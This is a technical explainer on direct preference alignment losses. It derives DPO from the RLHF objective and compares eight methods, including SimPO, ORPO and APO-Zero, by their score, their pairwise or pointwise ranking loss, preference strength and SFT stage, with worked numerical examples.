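# Pairwise and Pointwise Losses, Preference Strength and Supervised Fine-Tuning in Direct Alignment

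## From preference pairs to a direct training loss

Direct alignment algorithms adjust a language model to human preferences. The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which a person or another AI model has judged better. The algorithm computes a loss from these judgments, a number that training makes as small as possible, so that the better answers become more probable relative to the worse ones. The best-known example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

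The established method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It needs a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then a reinforcement learning stage in which the language model writes answers and is trained on the rewards they receive. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce this pipeline in the open when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and that most "aligned" models had only been trained to imitate good answers. People did not find data and settings with which DPO worked well until about the autumn of that year, after which many variants appeared.

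Many of the papers on those variants report an advantage over DPO, but they used different training recipes, so a reader can't tell which part of a method produced the gain. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) compares eight of the methods under one recipe. Understanding the comparison requires a few basic quantities and the derivation of DPO, which most of the other methods modify at some step.

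### Log-probabilities, pairs and preferences

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products quickly become tiny, so people work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

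$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, which this literature calls the policy, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before the $i$-th. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41 (all logarithms here and below are natural). Further tokens can only lower the sum, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities whatever their quality. Some methods therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation. In the example this gives −0.80, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of 0.45 per token.

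Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the log-probability directly. It takes a prompt with one good response and lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. For the three-token response, the loss starts at 2.41 and would reach zero if the model produced that response with certainty. SFT teaches a model to answer like its examples, but the examples include no bad answers. Good examples are also hard to collect, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that it is often easier to get people to say which of two answers is better than to get experts to write good ones.

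A preference pair records such a judgment as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", the chosen response might be "Air scatters blue light more than red" and the rejected one "It reflects the sea".

To learn from pairs one needs some assumption about how judgments arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x, y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

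$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x, y_w)}}{e^{r^*(x, y_w)} + e^{r^*(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_w) - r^*(x, y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the answer about scattered light has reward 2 and the one about the sea has reward 1, the model predicts that raters prefer the answer about scattered light 73% of the time, since $\sigma(2 - 1) \approx 0.73$. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Preference pairs therefore provide information only about the difference between rewards, not their absolute level, and the derivation below relies on this.

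In RLHF, developers fit the reward model $r_\phi$, a network, to the pairs by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l))$, averaged over the data. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which makes the recorded judgments as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

The last ingredient is a measure of how far one model has moved from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy $\pi$ from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log ratio of their probabilities, taken over responses that $\pi$ itself produces:

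$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the policy gives each response the same probability as the reference does, and positive otherwise. For example, if there are only two possible responses, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19.

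### The objective behind DPO

In its reinforcement learning stage, RLHF looks for the policy that earns a high reward while staying near the reference policy, which is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The sum is the average reward of the policy's responses to one prompt, and RLHF averages the whole expression over the prompts in the data. The factor β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy could drift to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Because text consists of discrete tokens, one cannot differentiate this objective through the sampled responses in the usual way, so practitioners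 turned to reinforcement learning algorithms, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Rafailov and colleagues instead used the objective's exact solution, already known from earlier work, to remove the reward from the problem in a few steps of algebra.

First, write the KL term out as a sum of log ratios, each weighted by the policy's probability of the response, and merge it with the sum of rewards. Then flip the sign, so that the maximum becomes a minimum, and divide by β. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, which leaves

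$$\min_{\pi} \; \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{w(x, y)} \qquad \text{with} \quad w(x, y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. It is not quite one, because the reweighted values do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum repairs that. The sum is called the partition function:

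$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

With the division in place, the objective is a true KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference but not on the policy under training, only the divergence matters for the minimum, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore

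$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

In the earlier example about the sky, the right answer has reward 2 and the wrong one has reward 1. Suppose these are the only possible answers, and the reference policy assigns them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. At β = 1, the reweighted values are 0.2 · e² = 1.48 and 0.8 · e¹ = 2.17, so $Z(x)$ is 3.65. The optimal policy therefore gives the right answer a probability of 0.40, which is twice its probability under the reference policy but still less than half. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, that probability rises to 0.93.

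For a real language model the formula is of little direct use. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens. But the formula also works backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example at β = 1, the log ratio is log(0.405/0.2) = 0.705 for the right answer and log(0.595/0.8) = −0.295 for the wrong one. Adding log 3.65 = 1.295 to each recovers the rewards, 2 and 1.

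The unknown term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the same for both answers, since it depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference of the two rewards, and in the difference the term cancels: 0.705 − (−0.295) = 1, the same gap as 2 − 1. So

$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

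and every quantity on the right is one that a language model can compute. What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the recorded judgments by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. To keep the formula short, write $\hat{r}_\theta(x, y)$ for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with both probabilities taken for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The DPO loss on one pair is then

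$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over all the pairs in the data.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both log ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5 = 0.69. At the optimum of the toy example, the loss would be −log 0.73 = 0.31 on a pair where the rater picked the right answer. The KL penalty now enters implicitly through the reference policy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, so the loss has no separate term for it. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward, which explains their paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

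Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality under these assumptions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They also prove that an implicit reward can represent every family of reward functions that differ only in this way, provided the reference gives every response some probability. However, the cancellation requires two responses to the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms differ between prompts, and a loss on a single response has no second term to cancel the first.

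The guarantee also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. A real network has limited capacity and is trained on perhaps one pair per prompt, so the quality of the resulting model has to be tested empirically. The first results were encouraging, though they came from models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are now considered very small. In a human study of Reddit summaries, raters preferred DPO's summaries to those of a PPO-trained model in 58% of comparisons.

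### Four design choices

The parts of a loss that works directly on the policy can be changed, and four of them account for most of the differences among such losses.

- The score is the number that the loss computes for a response from its probability. DPO uses the log ratio to the reference, but one can do without a reference.
- The ranking loss either compares the scores of the two responses (pairwise) or pushes each score up or down against a fixed zero point (pointwise).
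- The preference strength β multiplies the score in most of these losses. Some methods have no such factor.
- The SFT stage can come before preference training, as in DPO, or form part of the same loss. A one-stage loss has a weight λ that balances its preference term against its SFT term.

The table places the eight methods by these choices, as their inventors designed them and as Gorbatovski and colleagues classify them.

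| Method | Score | Length normalisation | Ranking loss | β | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) | log ratio to reference | no | pairwise | yes | before |
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | log ratio to reference | no | pairwise | yes | before |
| SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) | log-probability, no reference | yes | pairwise | yes | before |
| ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) | log odds | yes | pairwise | no | in the same loss |
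| ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) | log odds | yes | pointwise | no | in the same loss |
| NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) | log ratio to reference | no | pointwise | yes | before |
| Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) | log ratio to reference | no | pointwise | yes | before |
| APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization Zero) | log ratio to reference | no | pointwise | yes | before |

Cal-DPO only partly fits its row in the table, because its loss compares the two responses and also sets a separate target for each. Gorbatovski and colleagues count it as pointwise. The table also shows why published results are hard to compare. ORPO, for example, differs from DPO in score, normalisation, β and SFT stage all at once.

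### The shared setup of the central study

Gorbatovski and colleagues at T-Tech dealt with this by training all eight methods in the same two stages, SFT and then preference training, and by adding a β to ORPO and ASFT. They first posted the study in February 2025. The version described here is the 2026 one for the ICML conference.

They trained five open models that had no prior instruction training: Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Mistral 7B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B from Alibaba (B stands for billions of parameters). All date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by 2026 standards. The data came from three kinds of task.

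- For general instruction following, the Llama and Mistral models went through SFT on UltraChat, a set of 207,865 machine-written conversations, and then through preference training on 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback, where the judgments come from GPT-4 and not from people. The team wrote "UF" for this setup.
- For summarisation, Llama 3.2 3B learned from Reddit TL;DR, a set of forum posts with short summaries: 41,947 examples for SFT and 73,396 preference pairs.
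- For mathematics, the Qwen models used Math_CoT, a collection of worked solutions with 78,080 examples for SFT and 52,864 pairs.

To test separately whether ORPO and ASFT gain from a prior SFT stage, the team used UltraFeedback's chosen responses for SFT as well, so that UltraChat would not add extra knowledge.

The team then ran a grid search for each method, combining up to four learning rates (the size of the training steps), from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, with at least six values of β. The range of β depended on the method, for example 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 to 5 for SimPO on the Llama models. A run took 3 to 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and all the experiments together took about 651 GPU-days. Few academic groups could run experiments on that scale, which is the main reason to give the comparison weight. The search was not perfectly even, though, since on Mistral 7B ORPO got eleven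 values of β and DPO got six. The headline figures come from each method's best settings, so a method with a larger grid had more chances to get a good score by luck.

For the instruction-following models, the scores come from three benchmarks in which another language model acts as judge.

- AlpacaEval 2 reports how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model on 805 everyday instructions, and its length-controlled win rate adjusts that share for answer length.
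- Arena-Hard does a similar comparison with a baseline on 500 difficult queries from real users.
- MT-Bench has the judge grade answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

Such judges have biases, including one towards long answers. On the Reddit task, GPT-4o compared 500 summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. Only the mathematics results don't rely on a judge, because a program can check the final answer. They cover six sets of problems, from school exercises (GSM8K) to competition questions (AIME), and are averaged over four random seeds.

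The study covers only offline preference pairs, which were fixed before training began, so no method could sample new answers from the improving model and have them judged. Gorbatovski and colleagues also left out rankings of more than two answers and data with richer feedback, so that differences between pipelines would not be mistaken for differences between losses. They say that their conclusions do not automatically carry over to online training, where the pairs change along with the model.

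## The score given to each response

The scores rank the two responses in a pair, and a pairwise loss is small only if the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The gradient of the score, which is its rate of change with respect to each of the model's weights, determines how strongly training changes the probability of each response.

In a made-up example partway through training, the chosen response has 10 tokens and the rejected one has 40. The policy gives them log-probabilities of −12 and −32, while the reference policy gives them −15 and −31. Training has therefore made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one slightly less probable. The calculations below use β = 1, since β only multiplies the scores.

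### The log ratio to the reference policy

DPO, IPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all use the score that comes out of the DPO derivation:

$$r_{\text{ref}}(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The chosen response scores −12 + 15 = 3 and the rejected one scores −32 + 31 = −1. A response gets a high score when it has become more probable than it was under the reference, even if it is still improbable.

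Because the reference is frozen, its log-probability is constant and drops out of the gradient, which is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This gradient is a sum over tokens with equal weights, so a long response contributes more terms than a short one.

Computing this score usually means keeping a second copy of the model in memory as the reference. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this copy takes 70 to 140 GB, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The saving from removing it can be smaller in practice. On an 8B model and eight H100 GPUs, the reference-free method in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) cut run time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. A footnote in the paper adds that DPO could match this memory use by running the reference model separately from training. This is easy with fixed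 pairs, because the reference's log-probabilities never change, so one can compute them once and store two numbers per pair.

### Average log-likelihood

SimPO scores a response by its log-probability per token:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This score needs no reference model, and it is higher when the response is more probable in absolute terms. In the example, the chosen response scores lower than the rejected one (−1.2 against −0.8), although it scores higher under the log ratio.

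Meng and colleagues chose this score because of such reversals. They argue that a loss should directly train the average log-likelihood, because text generation roughly follows it and involves no reference model. They tested a DPO-trained model on pairs from UltraFeedback. Among the pairs that the model's implicit reward ordered correctly, almost half had a higher average log-likelihood for the rejected response.

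This argument is imprecise, because a model that samples one token at a time generates a whole response with probability equal to the product of its token probabilities, which here is e⁻¹² for the chosen response and e⁻³² for the rejected one. The average matters directly only in procedures that use it to rank finished candidates, such as beam search.

A stronger reason to divide by length is that the undivided sum works badly as a score without a reference model. In the example, the sum puts the chosen response 20 ahead, mostly because it is shorter, so the loss is already near zero and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. When the chosen response is longer, it starts far behind. Training then has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to put it ahead, and Meng and colleagues warn that this can make the model's output degenerate.

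When Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation from SimPO, the models began to write long, repetitive text. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a Mistral 7B base model after SFT, and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the instruction-tuned version. The rank correlation between the length of held-out responses and their average log-likelihood was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. DPO lies in between because a long response has a low log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and much of the effect of length cancels in the ratio.

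*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) normalised DPO's own score by dividing each response's log ratio by its number of tokens when training Llama 3 8B Instruct. Answers became about 10% shorter on average, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. However, plain DPO reached 43.7% in the same paper after further tuning, so the effect on length is better established than the effect on quality.

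Normalisation also changes the gradient, which becomes $\frac{1}{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. In the example, each token of the chosen response has a weight of 0.1 and each token of the rejected response has a weight of 0.025, whereas DPO weights all tokens equally.

### Log odds

SimPO was not the first method to use the average. ORPO had already used it, inside a different formula. Write $p$ for the length-normalised probability, $p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$. The score in ORPO and ASFT is then

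$$r_{\text{odds}}(x, y) = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

This score doesn't need a reference model either. In the example, $p$ is 0.30 for the chosen response and 0.45 for the rejected one, so their scores are −0.84 and −0.20.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced this score in *ORPO* to address a weakness of SFT. When they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses of a preference dataset, the probabilities of the rejected responses rose too, because nothing in the SFT loss lowers them. They therefore added a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. They interpret odds of $k$ to mean that the model is $k$ times as likely to produce the response as not to produce it. This holds only if $p$ is a true probability, and Gorbatovski and colleagues note that it no longer is after length normalisation.

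The gradient takes three steps. First split the logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \frac{p}{1-p} = \nabla_\theta \log p - \nabla_\theta \log(1 - p)$$

By the chain rule, the last term equals $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$, so subtracting it adds $\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. Since $\nabla_\theta p = p\, \nabla_\theta \log p$, everything can be expressed through the gradient of $\log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \frac{p}{1-p} = \left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\right) \nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log p}{1 - p}$$

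$\log p$ is SimPO's score. The gradient of the log odds therefore points in the same direction as the gradient of SimPO's score, but is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − p). This factor is 1.11 at p = 0.1, 1.67 at p = 0.4 and 10 at p = 0.9, so it is largest for responses that are already likely under the model. Hong and colleagues write that the factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but their formula implies the opposite.

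Without length normalisation, the factor would have practically no effect. A response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 has a normalised $p$ of 0.37 but a full probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. One minus that number is practically 1, so the factor would be too, and the log odds would equal the ordinary log-likelihood of −100.

The log odds stay close to SimPO's score even with normalisation. Zhao and colleagues show that when the chosen response has a slightly higher average log-likelihood, ORPO's preference term is nearly the same as a reference-free, length-normalised DPO loss with $\beta = 1/(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the rejected response's value. If both responses have a $p$ near 0.4, this term behaves much like SimPO with a $\beta$ of 1.67 and no margin.

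### AlphaPO and forward KL

Two further scores change the shape of the function. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, use

$$r_\alpha(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{-\alpha/|y|}\right) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 - p^{-\alpha}\right)$$

which needs no reference. As α approaches 0, the score becomes SimPO's β log p. At α = 1 it is β(1 − 1/p), and at α = −1 it is β(p − 1), a straight line in $p$.

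The AlphaPO score is meant to control likelihood displacement. Training on pairs often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, because a pairwise loss depends only on the gap between them. The probability then moves to other responses, which may be good or bad. The gradient of the AlphaPO score is $\beta\, p^{-\alpha}\, \nabla_\theta \log p$, so α determines which responses are pushed hardest. At α = 1, the factor $p^{-\alpha}$ is 2.5 for p = 0.4 and 1.25 for p = 0.8, so the push is stronger for unlikely responses. A negative α makes it stronger for likely responses, as the log odds does.

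Gupta and colleagues took the shape from f-DPO, an earlier generalisation of DPO by Wang and colleagues that replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance. The usual penalty, often called reverse KL, averages the log ratio over responses from the policy. Forward KL averages over responses from the reference instead, and so penalises the policy for giving up responses that the reference would produce. With this penalty, the quantity to maximise for one prompt is

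$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) - \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't bring any gain, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ must be the same number $c(x)$ for every response. The derivative is $r(x, y) + \beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Solving for the reward gives $c(x) - \beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, and $c(x)$ cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as log Z(x) does in DPO. What remains is the forward-KL score:

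$$r_{\text{fKL}}(x, y) = -\beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

This score needs a reference policy. It rewards keeping a response at least as probable as before much more than raising its probability further, because it can never exceed zero but drops steeply once the policy gives the response a lower probability than the reference does. Its gradient is $\beta\, (\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. In the example, the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ is e⁻³ = 0.05 for the chosen response and e¹ = 2.72 for the rejected one, so training pushes the rejected response down about 55 times as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. Under DPO, the corresponding factors are equal.

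Here are all the scores for the same pair, with the plain sum of log-probabilities for comparison.

| Score | Chosen (10 tokens) | Rejected (40 tokens) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, not normalised | −12 | −32 | chosen |
| Log ratio to reference | 3 | −1 | chosen |
| Forward KL | −0.05 | −2.72 | chosen |
| Average log-likelihood (SimPO) | −1.2 | −0.8 | rejected |
| Log odds | −0.84 | −0.20 | rejected |
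| AlphaPO, α = 1 | −2.32 | −1.23 | rejected |

The last three scores rank any pair of responses in the same order, because each rises whenever $p$ rises. The forward-KL score ranks them in the same order as the log ratio, because it rises whenever the ratio rises. Changing the shape of the function changes the size of the gap between two scores and the strength of the training update, but only length normalisation or a reference can change which response scores higher.

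### What the reference policy restrains

Rearranging DPO's score difference shows what the reference does in a pairwise loss:

$$\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The second bracket is a fixed number for each pair. In the example it is −15 + 31 = 16, so the reference already preferred the chosen response by 16, largely because of its length. The policy prefers it by 20, and DPO counts only the improvement of 4. If the reference had instead preferred the rejected response by 16, a policy that still preferred it by 12 would have the same score difference of 4 and therefore the same DPO loss. A DPO-trained model can thus order a pair correctly by its implicit reward while still giving the rejected response a higher probability.

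The reference therefore sets a separate threshold for each pair, and the training signal fades once the policy has moved far enough past it. SimPO instead uses a constant margin γ as the threshold for every pair. Gupta and colleagues consider this an advantage because the reference may be a poor guide when the preference data are noisy or come from other models. Meng and colleagues similarly suspect that staying close to a weak reference does not help.

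Zhao and colleagues blended the reference model's gap with a constant margin. In their tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a blend did better than either alone, but it barely beat a carefully tuned SimPO, scoring 48.5% against 48.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

Reference-free scores contain no information about where the model started. SimPO's loss is therefore the same for a small, useful change and for one that damages the model's other abilities, as long as both produce the same score gaps. Meng and colleagues concede that the model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. With proper tuning, they did not see this happen, and their models stayed reasonably close to the starting point. They attribute this to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training.

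DPO also gives weaker protection than the KL penalty in RLHF, which applies to whatever the policy generates during training. The DPO loss depends only on the two recorded responses. Likelihood displacement occurs under DPO too.

### SimPO's uniform reference

Gorbatovski and colleagues note that one can treat SimPO like the reference-based methods by assuming a uniform reference policy. In the simplest version, every response has the same reference probability, so the log ratio equals log π plus a constant that cancels when the two responses in a pair are compared.

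That version yields the plain sum of log-probabilities. To get SimPO's average, take a reference that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so that its log-probability for a response is −|y| log V. Dividing the log ratio by length gives

$$\frac{1}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \log V$$

and log V cancels within a pair. The division is essential. Without it, the random reference would add log V for every token, which is 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000, and the longer response would nearly always win.

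Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give the idea a basis in reinforcement learning. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over responses. Over a finite set of responses, this amounts to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. The same algebra as in DPO then gives a reward of β log π plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The derivation doesn't include length normalisation or the margin, which they state are later additions made for practical reasons.

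This reference is a poor anchor because no developer wants a model that resembles random text, and their experiments illustrate the risk. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using online reinforcement learning with a reward model and the entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the usual KL penalty works well, all three models over-optimised, exploiting the reward model and producing worse summaries. Lower rates stabilised the 1B and 6.9B models, but the 2.8B model still failed to beat its SFT starting point. For the 1B model, setting the bonus to zero worked about as well as using it.

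These were single runs on old, small models, and none used SimPO itself. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works offline because the fixed dataset and the margin do part of what the reference would otherwise do. If they are right, SimPO's good offline results are not evidence that the reference can be dropped in online training.

### What a derivation guarantees

DPO's log ratio is derived from a reward-maximisation problem. Under the assumptions of that derivation, the trained policy is the one that best balances reward against distance from the reference. Hong and colleagues don't derive ORPO's log odds from such a problem, so a low ORPO loss shows that the model separates the recorded pairs, but not that the policy is the best solution to any stated problem.

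The lack of a derivation doesn't mean that log odds train worse models. Real training doesn't meet DPO's assumptions, and length normalisation, the part of SimPO that mattered most in Meng and colleagues' tests, has no derivation either. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with both kinds of score under one recipe and found no consistent difference in quality.

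## Comparing two responses or judging each alone

A ranking loss combines the two scores of a preference pair into a single number to minimise. Its derivative with respect to each score determines how strongly training raises or lowers that score. The table gives the ranking losses of the eight methods, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses before any scaling by β. It omits the SFT term in the original ORPO and ASFT losses.

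| Method | Type | Loss on one pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l)$ |
| IPO | pairwise | $\left(r_w - r_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ |
| SimPO | pairwise | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l - \gamma)$ |
| ORPO | pairwise | $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ |
| ASFT | pointwise | $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$ |
| NCA | pointwise | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta r_w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$ |
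| APO-Zero | pointwise | $-\sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l)$ |
| Cal-DPO | mixed | $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + \left(r_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(r_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ |

### Losses on the gap

The pairwise losses depend only on the gap between the two scores, $r_w - r_l$. DPO and ORPO have the same form but differ in the score and in β. SimPO adds the margin γ, so its loss is small only when β times the gap is well above γ.

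IPO differs from DPO when the gap is large. DPO's loss approaches zero as the gap grows but never reaches it, so DPO keeps widening the gap, though more and more weakly, even on pairs that the model already orders correctly. IPO has a target gap of 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1, and its loss pushes the two scores back together when the gap exceeds that target. According to Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, this is meant to stop the gap from growing without bound and so reduce overfitting to a fixed dataset.

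In the pair from the previous section, the chosen response had 10 tokens and a log ratio of 3, and the rejected response had 40 tokens and a log ratio of −1. DPO's loss at β = 1 is 0.02. IPO's loss at β = 0.1 is 1, because the gap of 4 between the log ratios is 1 below the target of 5. SimPO and ORPO use scores that rank the rejected response higher, so their losses are high, at 1.95 for SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1, and 1.06 for ORPO.

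### Losses with a fixed zero point

A pointwise loss has one part for each response. ASFT's is the simplest: it is small when the chosen score is far above zero and the rejected score far below. With the log odds as the score, it turns into a familiar loss from statistics. Putting $r = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ into the logistic function gives

$$\sigma(r) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}} = p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma(-r) = 1 - p$$

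so ASFT's preference term equals

$$-\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l)$$

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with the label "yes" for the chosen response and "no" for the rejected one. The term $-\log p_w$ is the SFT loss on the chosen response divided by its length, so, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, ASFT's preference term already contains a form of SFT.

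The log odds are zero at $p = 0.5$, where the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.5. That value does not separate good answers from bad ones. In the example, the chosen response has $p = 0.30$ and the rejected one has $p = 0.45$, so both are below 0.5, on the "no" side.

NCA and APO-Zero score a response by its log ratio to the reference policy, so a score of zero means that the response is as probable as it was under the reference. The chosen score $r_w$ appears in two terms of NCA's loss, one that raises it and one that lowers it. The loss's derivative with respect to $r_w$ is $\beta\left(1.5\,\sigma(\beta r_w) - 1\right)$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta r_w) = 2/3$, or $\beta r_w = \log 2$. At β = 1, NCA therefore raises the chosen response's probability until it is twice that under the reference, and lowers it if it is higher than that. The rejected response's score has no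 such limit and is always pushed down, but the gradient shrinks as the score falls.

APO-Zero's loss always lies between −1 and 1. Its gradient with respect to each response's score $r$ has magnitude $\beta\,\sigma(\beta r)\left(1 - \sigma(\beta r)\right)$, which at β = 1 is 0.25 for a score of 0 and only 0.02 for a score of 4 or −4. The loss therefore raises a chosen response's score as weakly when it is very low as when it is very high. This makes the loss insensitive to mislabelled pairs but slow to correct serious errors.

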